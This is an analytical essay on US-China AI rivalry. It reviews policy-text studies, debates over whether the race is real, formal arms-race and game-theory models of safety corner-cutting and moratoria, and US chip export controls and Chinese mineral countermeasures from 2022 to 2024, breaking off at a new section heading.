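Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used a computer program to compare American and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The program linked two terms if they tended to occur within 15 words of each other, then measured each term's place in the network of links. The first row of the table gives the share of other terms to which each term is linked. The second row gives higher scores to terms that are linked to well-connected terms. Guo and Zhang take a high score as a sign of where a government actually applies its rules. The third row measures how strongly a term is associated with "safety", or with the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. A score of zero in this row means that the two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and a score of one means that they always occur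 together.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Most widely linked terms | risk 0.388, AI 0.367, right 0.367 | *anquan* 0.286, AI 0.245, model 0.225 |
| Terms with the best-connected neighbours | education 0.437, employment 0.401, finance 0.401 | generated content 0.484, labelling 0.460, content 0.421 |
| Terms closest to "safety" or *anquan* | robustness 0.383, reliability 0.342 | stability 0.242, testing 0.226 |

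Neither country appears among the leading terms in the other's texts. This is weak evidence that the governments do not fear each other, because the collection includes laws, executive orders and statements of principle, such as Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and rules for domestic companies would rarely name a foreign enemy. The American texts treat safety mostly as an engineering problem, while the Chinese texts connect it with stability and with rules about what AI systems may publish, which supports the idea that Beijing worries about control at home.

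Results depend heavily on the choice of document. In their study of American texts, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also compared Biden's order with an NSCAI report that they date to 2019. The report refers to China 696 times. Military themes account for 10.67 percent of the labels they attached to the report and 1.60 percent of those for the order, while regulation accounts for 3.34 percent in the report and 20.32 percent in the order.

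Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that security bodies talk about enemies because that is their job, while the White House under Biden talked about managing risk. But the calm wording of Biden's executive order on AI understates how concerned his administration was about Chinese AI. The administration had imposed the chip controls a year earlier, and Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials had come back to China.

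### Whether the two governments fear different things

The record mostly supports the common claim that Washington fears Chinese dominance in AI, while Beijing mainly fears that others will deny it technology and that it will lose control at home. American commissions and politicians talk about who will lead, and Chinese leaders talk about self-reliance and stability. Even Qi, an academic who argues for a more nuanced view of the relationship, describes the United States as repeatedly restricting China to strengthen a one-sided advantage.

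The Chinese military is the main exception. The People's Liberation Army has been moving towards what it calls "intelligentized warfare", and Chinese military lawmakers and experts describe AI as "a focal point in major power competition", according to He and Heeks. They also cite a review of Chinese-language articles by military experts, most of whom saw serious obstacles to the army's use of AI and expected the United States to stay ahead. These writers seem concerned about American AI itself, much as Americans are about China's.

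Beijing fears being cut off from chips by Washington. It usually responds by building up its own industry, and American officials can then cite the stronger industry as a reason for more controls. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this a snowball effect, in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. The two governments could therefore belong to one security complex even though they fear different things.

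Much of what Beijing calls AI security concerns domestic control and is independent of Washington. The Communist Party would want to decide what chatbots tell Chinese citizens even if the United States had no AI companies. Not every Chinese document about *anquan* is therefore evidence of mutual threat.

### Whether the race is real or rhetorical

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge has written that the story of a race with China to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2025 he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, that its leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that there was no sign of a Manhattan Project-style investment. They said the real race to AGI was between American companies, which used China to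 justify it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, one of whom summarised their work in the Transformer article, have since traced how technology firms spread the story. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. When the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every proposal. The data company Scale AI and the software firm Palantir warned of the Chinese threat while winning large Pentagon contracts. The story is also useful to companies that want to avoid regulation.

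This is good evidence about motives, but a claim can be true even if a firm profits from it. Anthropic and Nvidia both invoke the contest with China but disagree about chip controls, so the story cannot simply be a cover for one commercial agenda. If American fears date from the State Council's 2017 plan, as the article reports, then American companies amplified a concern that a Chinese document had helped to start.

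The claim that China is not racing is also open to doubt. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Their companies spend far less than American firms do. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But this gap may reflect what Chinese companies can afford more than what they want. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear to be racing, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that it already has.

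He and Heeks studied the broader idea of an "AI Cold War" by searching academic databases for the phrase. They reviewed 62 publications that had appeared by 2024, along with reports from governments and think tanks. Critics in this literature argue that Americans exaggerate Chinese capabilities, that technology firms and defence contractors benefit from the exaggeration, and that talk of a cold war encourages militarisation, discourages joint research and pushes other countries to take sides. Some recall the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on inflated estimates of Soviet strength. Searching for the phrase "AI Cold War" tends to find work by people with strong feelings about it, so the review is more useful for learning the arguments than for judging how widely experts hold them.

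The argument that Americans exaggerate the threat from Chinese AI has also weakened, because Chinese models are now only months behind American ones. Earlier figures made China look further behind. One of the reviewed works counted 61 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones, and a 2024 index of governments' readiness for AI ranked China 23rd. It is now much harder to argue that Americans overestimate China's models, though critics can still say they overestimate its intentions.

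### The case that the fear is accurate

Several of the works that He and Heeks reviewed defend the security framing. Most AI advances have both military and civilian uses, AI is harder to contain within borders than missiles are, and both governments are funding military applications. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argued in 2018 that China and Russia were investing in AI to shift the balance of power. He warned that the United States could take its superiority for granted and lose it, as the Royal Navy lost its lead in aircraft carriers. The Pentagon aims for "decisive superiority on the battlefield" in its 2023 AI strategy, and its request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

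Bartley thinks events have confirmed the early warnings, since Beijing has brought AI under closer central direction in the name of security. Other analysts fear for nuclear deterrence because, as Rendall and colleagues describe the worry, advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, exposing them to a first strike. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if the attacker had superintelligence.

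The two camps are partly arguing about different claims. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence counts against the claim that China is in a national sprint to AGI, but the military argument doesn't depend on that claim. An army that uses ordinary AI to choose targets faster is dangerous to its enemies whether or not its government believes in superintelligence, and so is an open-weight model that can break into networks. Graylin takes roughly this position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepting that the competition and its risks are real but questioning the idea of a finish line. A Lowy Institute commentary adds that Chinese laboratories could probably follow closely if American ones reached superintelligence, much as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb. American fear of Chinese military and hacking abilities therefore seems well founded, but the fear that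 falling a few months behind would mean permanent defeat seems much less so.

Qi, who teaches at Peking University, sorts AI relationships by how severe the risks are and how easily anyone can identify them in advance, rejecting the choice between competition and cooperation. If a risk is severe but easy to identify, even distrustful governments have reason to guard against it together. If it is mild and easy to identify, they can develop the technology jointly, as in epidemic forecasting. Mild risks that are hard to identify lead to cautious separation. Severe risks that are hard to identify, such as Qi's example of AI in military command and decision-making, lead to racing and confrontation because neither side can judge the other's intentions or ability to manage the danger.

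The scheme explains how the same two governments can compete over military AI and still agree to discuss its dangers. It is less clear about who decides how severe a risk is, and Qi accepts that governments judge severity differently. By Qi's reasoning, the risks that drive governments to race include an AI system escaping its developers' control, because it could do severe harm and current tests might well fail to reveal the danger beforehand. Tests that both countries trusted would make cooperation more likely, even if relations between the two governments did not improve.

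## Arms-race models applied to AI

Since the 1930s, scholars have used equations to describe rivalries in which each side's moves provoke the other's, as in Rhodium Group's snowball effect. The equations are useful because they turn a claim such as "the race will make both sides cut corners" into conditions that a reader can check against the United States and China. They cannot forecast what either country will do, and nobody has measured most of the quantities in them.

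### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, modelled two countries whose stocks of arms, x and y, change as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is how fast a country's stock of arms grows. The term ky represents fear. The coefficient k measures how strongly the first country reacts to each unit of arms the second one holds, and l does the same for the second country. The term −ax represents burden. Arms cost money, so the more a country has, the harder it is to add to them. The constants g and h cover whatever would make a country arm even against an unarmed rival, such as an old grievance or ambition.

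The race settles only if ab is larger than kl. Suppose the second country adds one unit of arms. The first country adds arms until the extra burden cancels the extra fear, which takes k/a units. The second country responds to each of those with l/b units, so one full round turns the original unit into kl/ab units. If that fraction is below one, each round is smaller than the last, and the stocks level off at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). If it is above one, each round is larger, and the stocks grow without limit.

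If a = b = 1, g = h = 10 and k = l = 0.5, then kl is 0.25 and both countries settle at 20 units. If k and l are instead 1.5, kl is 2.25 and both countries' holdings grow without limit. In that second case, if both start with nothing, each holds 20(exp(t/2) − 1) units after t years, which is 13 units after one year, 224 after five and about 2,950 after ten.

Because the condition depends on the product of k and l, one nervous country can't produce a runaway race if the other is calm enough. With k = 1.5 and l = 0.5, kl is 0.75 and the stocks settle at 100 and 60, still five and three times their levels in the calm case.

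The burden term, a, limits the race in Richardson's model, but it fits AI badly because a data centre, unlike a missile, can earn the money for the next one. If a is negative, a country's compute keeps growing even when k is zero and neither country fears the other. Rapid growth in both countries is therefore poor evidence of an arms race. The equations also have no term for holding a rival back, which is the purpose of export controls, and they treat the two countries' stocks as separate even though Chinese developers train models on American chips.

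A runaway race in Richardson's sense need not end in war either. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) summarises mixed evidence on whether arms races lead to war. Richardson's own work and other early studies found that rapid arming and war tend to go together. A 1987 study found no added risk of war from brief bursts of arming, and a 1997 study found none from nuclear build-ups or from races between bitter rivals.

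### The security dilemma

Richardson treated fear as a fixed number. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked what makes it larger or smaller. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe and provoke a response, even if neither wants war. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence (the offence-defence balance) and whether other states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones (distinguishability).

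The balance between offence and defence affects whether two countries can both be safe. Let r be the number of dollars an attacker must spend to overcome one dollar of defence. A country that spends x is safe from one that spends y if rx is at least y, and the other country is safe if ry is at least x. Both conditions can hold only if r is at least one. If r is 3, countries that spend 40 and 100 are both safe. If r is 0.5, each would have to spend at least twice as much as the other, which is impossible.

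Even when attack is easier than defense, states can be safer if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A peaceful state can then buy defensive weapons, and other states will learn something about its intentions from that choice. The danger is greatest when attack is easier and states cannot tell the two kinds of weapons apart.

It is hard to say what r would be for AI. Kot's Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), notes that scholars disagree on what offence and defence mean outside military affairs. An export control is defensive if it is meant to keep critical technology at home and offensive if it cripples the other country's industry, and the same control can do both. Hacking is no easier to classify, since a model that finds security flaws can help a network's owner as well as an intruder.

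Kot therefore concentrates on dual-use distinguishability, meaning how easily a state can tell civilian from military uses of a technology. Earlier writers treated this as a property of the technology. A general-purpose model has low distinguishability because the same system can help a hospital or an army. But the technology alone can't explain why Washington worries less about Taiwan's long dominance in advanced chips than about China's more recent rise, so Kot adds two features of the country that holds the technology: how far its private companies are subordinate to the state, and how far its civilian and military industries share technology, staff and factories.

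Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hidden fact after an observation, shows what happens when distinguishability falls. Suppose a share p of foreign buyers would pass a chip to their army. A warning sign, such as a defence contract, appears in a share q of these buyers and a share f of the innocent ones. The chance that a buyer with the sign is a military one is then

pq / (pq + (1 − p)f).

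If p is 20 percent, q is 90 percent and f is 10 percent, the chance is 69 percent for buyers with the sign and under 3 percent for those without it. Officials can refuse the 26 percent of buyers who show the sign and sell to everyone else. If f rises to 90 percent, the chance is 20 percent with or without the sign. Checking for the sign is then useless, so officials can only sell to all buyers or to none.

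Kot finds roughly this sequence in American policy. The thesis is a single case study that traces how China's state, companies and army became intertwined, and then how US export controls changed from the 1990s onwards. For years the US government approved dual-use exports to civilian buyers in China and refused those that would directly and significantly help the military. As Chinese companies became harder to separate from the state and the army, officials found they could no longer maintain this distinction and moved towards restricting exports to the whole country. Kot regards this shift as a major cause of escalation in the AI competition.

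The explanation is plausible, but a single case can't rule out a simpler explanation. American fear of China grew over the same period, and officials who already see a country as a rival will trust its companies less. Kot's argument also assumes that each government mainly wants security and would relax if the other could reassure it. Offensive realists, who think states seek as much power as they can get, would expect Washington to restrict advanced chips even if it could track where they all went. Kot finds that view too fatalistic to guide policy, but this isn't evidence against it. The American aim of global dominance in AI suggests that reassurance would resolve only part of the dispute.

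Kot tests only the American side of the dilemma. The thesis cites research showing that the United States has a larger and more mature security-technology sector than China and mixes public and private institutions more deeply. It also notes that American AI companies that once refused defence work increasingly accept it. By Kot's measures, Beijing has at least as much reason as Washington to treat the other's AI as military.

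### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the technology itself can cause a disaster for everyone, whereas for Richardson and Jervis the danger comes from the rival. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random from the range 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winning project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

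A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team can gain by cutting corners.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. If they all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, the added risk of disaster in races that the team would have won anyway. Setting gain equal to cost gives

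s = μ/(ne), capped at 1.

Two teams with full enmity and μ = 1 therefore choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both chose complete safety. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety. With four teams at full enmity, s falls to 0.25.

A team's choice of s depends on what it knows. When there are two teams and each knows only its own capability x, a team chooses s = x/(1 + e). If capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the other team. Both values are again capped at 1. The chances of disaster below are calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

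| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A weak team that knows only its own capability is reckless, because it can win only by cutting corners on safety. This leads to disaster only if the other team is also weak, since otherwise the stronger, more careful team wins. When the teams also know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a rival just behind it drops its precautions to stay ahead. Two strong teams can be as close as two weak ones. Making capabilities public is still safer than keeping them private in the third row of the table, where enmity is low and cutting corners gives a large advantage.

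The formula s = Δ/e also implies that widening its lead makes the United States safer only if the lead grows proportionally faster than the enmity this causes. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If the leader then widens its lead to 0.6 but raises enmity to 1 in the process, s falls to 0.6 and the risk doubles to 40 percent.

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced that certainty with a formula that leaves room for luck. If k is a team's capability minus its safety level, the first team wins with probability

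exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The parameter m measures decisiveness, or how reliably a better performance wins. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6, and over 99 percent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

When the model includes luck, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little corner-cutting then greatly improves a team's chances. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is high. In one worked case, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes riskier at m = 6. Below that, it is safer, because a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to take risks.

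Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress, hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, so the United States built faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows how a false belief can drive a race, but it was picked to fit the theory, and the United States kept building after it learned it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

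Nobody knows what m is for AI. Developers can predict fairly well how much additional compute will improve a model, which suggests a high value, but no one knows which research idea, if any, would start recursive self-improvement, which suggests a low value. The state of information is also mixed, because both governments can test released models while the strongest unreleased ones stay hidden. The arms-race models therefore can't show whether more openness between Washington and Beijing would make the race safer.

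The basic versions of both models assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. This assumption clearly fails for the United States and China, because the loser's AI can do harm too. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser's precautions count. The more those precautions counted, the more dangerous the race became, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival.

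The laggard may also deploy a risky system before anyone has learned to make it safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard holds back until it catches up if the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. China is a capable laggard, so whether it would hold back depends largely on how hostile the rivalry is.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

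The choice between racing and pausing can lead to very different results depending on how each government ranks the outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing while the other pauses. In a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, each side does best if both pause. The numbers below are one government's payoffs in an example of each game.

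| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a government should race whatever its rival does, because racing yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by pausing. In the stag hunt, racing while the rival pauses yields only 2, so a government should do whatever it expects the other to do. If it thinks the rival will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so it should pause if p is at least one half. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, but each government races because it doesn't trust the other to pause.

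Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their view, a government has reason to race only if it believes that superintelligence would be enormously powerful. That belief also makes it unwise to start a race, because losing control of something so powerful would be a catastrophe, and a rival that saw itself losing might start a war.

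The argument works against someone who expects both a decisive prize and a large risk of losing control. It is weaker against an official who believes in the prize and trusts American engineers to control the system, or one who expects neither and just wants a stronger economy. Governments also don't always want what is best for their citizens. A leader who would lose office by falling behind may prefer to race even if the country would be better off if both sides stopped.

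### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculated when one game turns into the other. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

In the model, each of two states either pauses, with safety s = 1, or races, with s = 0.85, which means a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1. Each state loses C in a catastrophe. σ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build the technology, and a larger σ makes the result of the race more random. A state that races against a pausing rival gets a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ.

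Let q be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. It should pause when its rival pauses if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × q − 1.

It should pause even when its rival races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × q − 1.

A joint moratorium is stable when both states meet the first condition, because neither then gains by breaking it. The state that is behind has the larger q, so its threshold decides the matter. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these minimum values of C:

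| The state pauses if C is at least | Even race | Front-runner, 80% likely to win | Laggard, 20% likely to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival pauses | 1.59 | 0.04 | 3.14 |
| Rival races | 8.86 | 2.95 | 14.78 |

In an even race, both states race if C is below 1.59. Between 1.59 and 8.86, they are in a stag hunt, where joint pausing and joint racing are both stable. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust. Above 8.86, each state pauses regardless of what the other does.

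In the uneven race, which looks more like the present one, the laggard will agree to pause only at a higher cost of catastrophe (C), because racing against a pausing leader would raise its chance of winning from 20 to 53 percent. When C is between 2.95 and 3.14, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome the paper calls Subversion. Above 3.14, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too. Joint racing is then no longer stable, so a pause requires less trust than in an even race.

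Anyone who takes human extinction seriously will put C far above these thresholds, but that doesn't mean a moratorium is close. In this model, a pause removes all the risk and one state still wins safely in the end, so the "moratorium" is closer to very careful development than to stopping. A real pause might leave the safety problem unsolved, and both countries would go without the technology's benefits while it lasted.

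The result also depends on how large governments believe the risk is. Roussel and colleagues take the 15 percent risk from surveys of researchers. If a government thinks the risk is 5 percent, the two thresholds in an even race become 2.93 and 5.16. Their evidence that the perceived danger is rising consists largely of open letters, American opinion polls, international summits, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. This evidence gives little indication of how Beijing would estimate C. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, describes whether the conditions now hold as "a separate question".

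### Slowing down when the rival can see it

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate g, expressed as a share of top development speed. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

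The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which summarises how dangerous it is to race from the point where safety has caught up. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level at that point cannot keep to a safe pace, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. If it is above (1 − g)α, the safe pace is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a much smaller hazard is enough to support restraint.

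Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Rival states may care more than firms do about relative position, which would put β close to α. At β = 1.9, with g = 0.5 and the other parameters unchanged, the lower cutoff drops from 0.5 to 0.05 while the upper one stays at 1. Bitter rivals lose almost nothing by slowing down together because they gain almost nothing from advancing together. But over nearly the whole range up to 1, they could just as easily end up racing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

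Restraint here depends on each side quickly noticing when the other speeds up. If developers can hide progress for a time L before they deploy it, one that cheats builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. With β back at 1, a constant hazard of 0.75 and a discount rate of 3, the formula allows restraint only if L is below about 0.27. One unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit rises to 0.61. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, found that when disaster risk is high, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other will quit first.

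The delay in detecting a rival's progress is a serious obstacle for the United States and China, since developers in both countries can keep a strong model private for months. Placing outside inspectors in the laboratories would shorten the delay, but each government would have to let the other learn what they found. The proposal to deter a breakthrough by threatening sabotage also depends on learning of the rival's progress early.

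### Whether "arms race" is the right name

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. It found that scholars tend to avoid calling the whole competition an arms race because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and most of its uses have nothing to do with weapons. Many prefer "technology race", while accepting that this race could include an arms race in military AI.

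Paul Scharre, a defence analyst whom Kot cites, reserves "arms race" for abnormal growth in military spending by two or more countries, as in the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Spending on military AI is far below that level. Justin Sherman and Jeffrey Ding object that the phrase puts states at the centre of a field built by companies and researchers who work across borders. Kot replies that states have been taking back control of this cross-border activity, and that "arms race" is an imperfect but fair metaphor for competition driven by fear of falling behind. Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

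The objection is strongest against Richardson's model, which treats arms purely as a burden. It also weakens the assumption of a single winner, since Kot cites research suggesting that a country gains more in the long run by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy than by having the most advanced version. But the model in *Racing to the Precipice* requires a prize for being first, a danger that everyone shares and a way to go faster by taking risks. A commercial product can meet all of these conditions, so the model can apply even if AI is not a weapon.

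AI's general usefulness is a bigger problem for a moratorium. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that states could verify a ban because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be integrated with the economy. That might be true of a secret government programme, but the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to millions of customers and train the next ones in the same data centres. If they build it, an inspector would face the problem Kot describes and would have to judge what a model was for before it was finished.

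## Chip export controls and China's countermeasures, 2022 to 2026

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips that China needs since October 2022, and China has responded by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs. Such restrictions can slow a rival only if it depends on the restricted goods. More recently, Beijing has also limited Chinese companies' purchases of American chips, even when Washington was willing to allow the sales.

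### How interdependence becomes a weapon

*Weaponised interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how ordinary commerce can give a government this power. The networks that carry the world's money, information and goods have hubs, a few points with far more connections than the rest. If a government has legal authority over a hub, and the laws and agencies to give orders to the companies there, it can learn about its rivals from what passes through (the panopticon effect) or cut them off (the chokepoint effect).

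Farrell and Newman compared the messaging system banks use for transfers with the internet. The United States and its allies could use bank messaging to gather information and to shut countries out, if they agreed to do so. On the internet, Washington didn't need its allies' agreement to make companies hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make those companies cut another country off.

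Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had earlier been more hopeful. They thought that global networks had several possible hubs and that lopsided dependence would shrink over time. Nye also argued that states with entangled economies would hesitate to attack each other because they would hurt themselves. The United States and China do depend on each other in chips and minerals, but both governments exploited that dependence.

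The sanctions scholar Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly to create a chokepoint, because a large market share isn't enough if buyers can go elsewhere. By Fishman's figures, Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, and China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths.

### The October 2022 rule

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which covered advanced chips, items for making them and computers that contain them. The Commerce Department's head of export administration explained the new strategy in the *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022). Washington had previously tried to keep a relative advantage over its competitors, but for advanced logic and memory chips it would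 now seek "as large of a lead as possible". Kendler justified this by pointing to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove the barriers between military research and civilian industry.

Exporters now needed a licence to send China any chip that could perform more than 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and exchange more than 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The link speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly share their results. BIS would refuse most applications by default.

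The rule also aimed to stop China from making such chips itself. Without a licence, nobody could send American tools or parts to Chinese factories capable of making:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with the three-dimensional transistors that modern processors use
- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below
- flash storage with 128 or more layers

American citizens and residents needed a licence to help these factories, even with foreign equipment.

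Most of the chips that BIS wanted to control are made in Taiwan, outside ordinary American jurisdiction. BIS reached them with a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The rule applied to TSMC's factories because they depend on American tools and software. In Farrell and Newman's terms, it gave Washington legal authority over a hub on another country's territory.

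BIS had restricted only chips that met both thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of the link to other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both, so within weeks the company began selling China the A800, which had the same processing power but was legal because its link was slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second.

Japan and the Netherlands agreed in 2023 to restrict exports of chip-making tools. That July, days after the Dutch government published its rules, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. Manufacturers use these metals in specialised chips, infrared optics and optical fibre, and China produces nearly all the world's gallium. Beijing cited national security, but the timing suggests that the measure was retaliation.

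### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test (BIS, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). It kept the old performance threshold but restated it as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The 2022 limit of 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers became a TPP of 300 × 16, or 4,800.

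A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* that BIS wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. According to Mondaq, the strictest controls applied to any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

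BIS also created a lower tier for weaker chips that it thought could still train military AI. According to Export Compliance Daily, a chip fell into this tier if it had a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92. An exporter had to notify the government before selling such a chip to China, and officials had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence.

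The table applies both versions of the rule to four Nvidia chips, using their technical specifications. The H200 came out after the 2022 rule but would have exceeded its thresholds.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link (GB per second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
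| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the revision, and it fell just below the lower tier on both measures. It had less than half the A100's processing performance but could read data from memory about twice as fast. That made it good at inference, because generating an answer requires reading the model's weights from memory repeatedly.

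In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, so that a Chinese firm with a good processor might still lack memory fast enough to use with it. BIS also added 24 types of chip-making equipment and three types of software to its controls, and put 140 organisations on the Entity List, a list of foreign bodies that American firms may not supply without a licence.

Beijing responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Its 2023 licensing rules had applied to exports to all countries, not only the United States.

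### The AI Diffusion Rule

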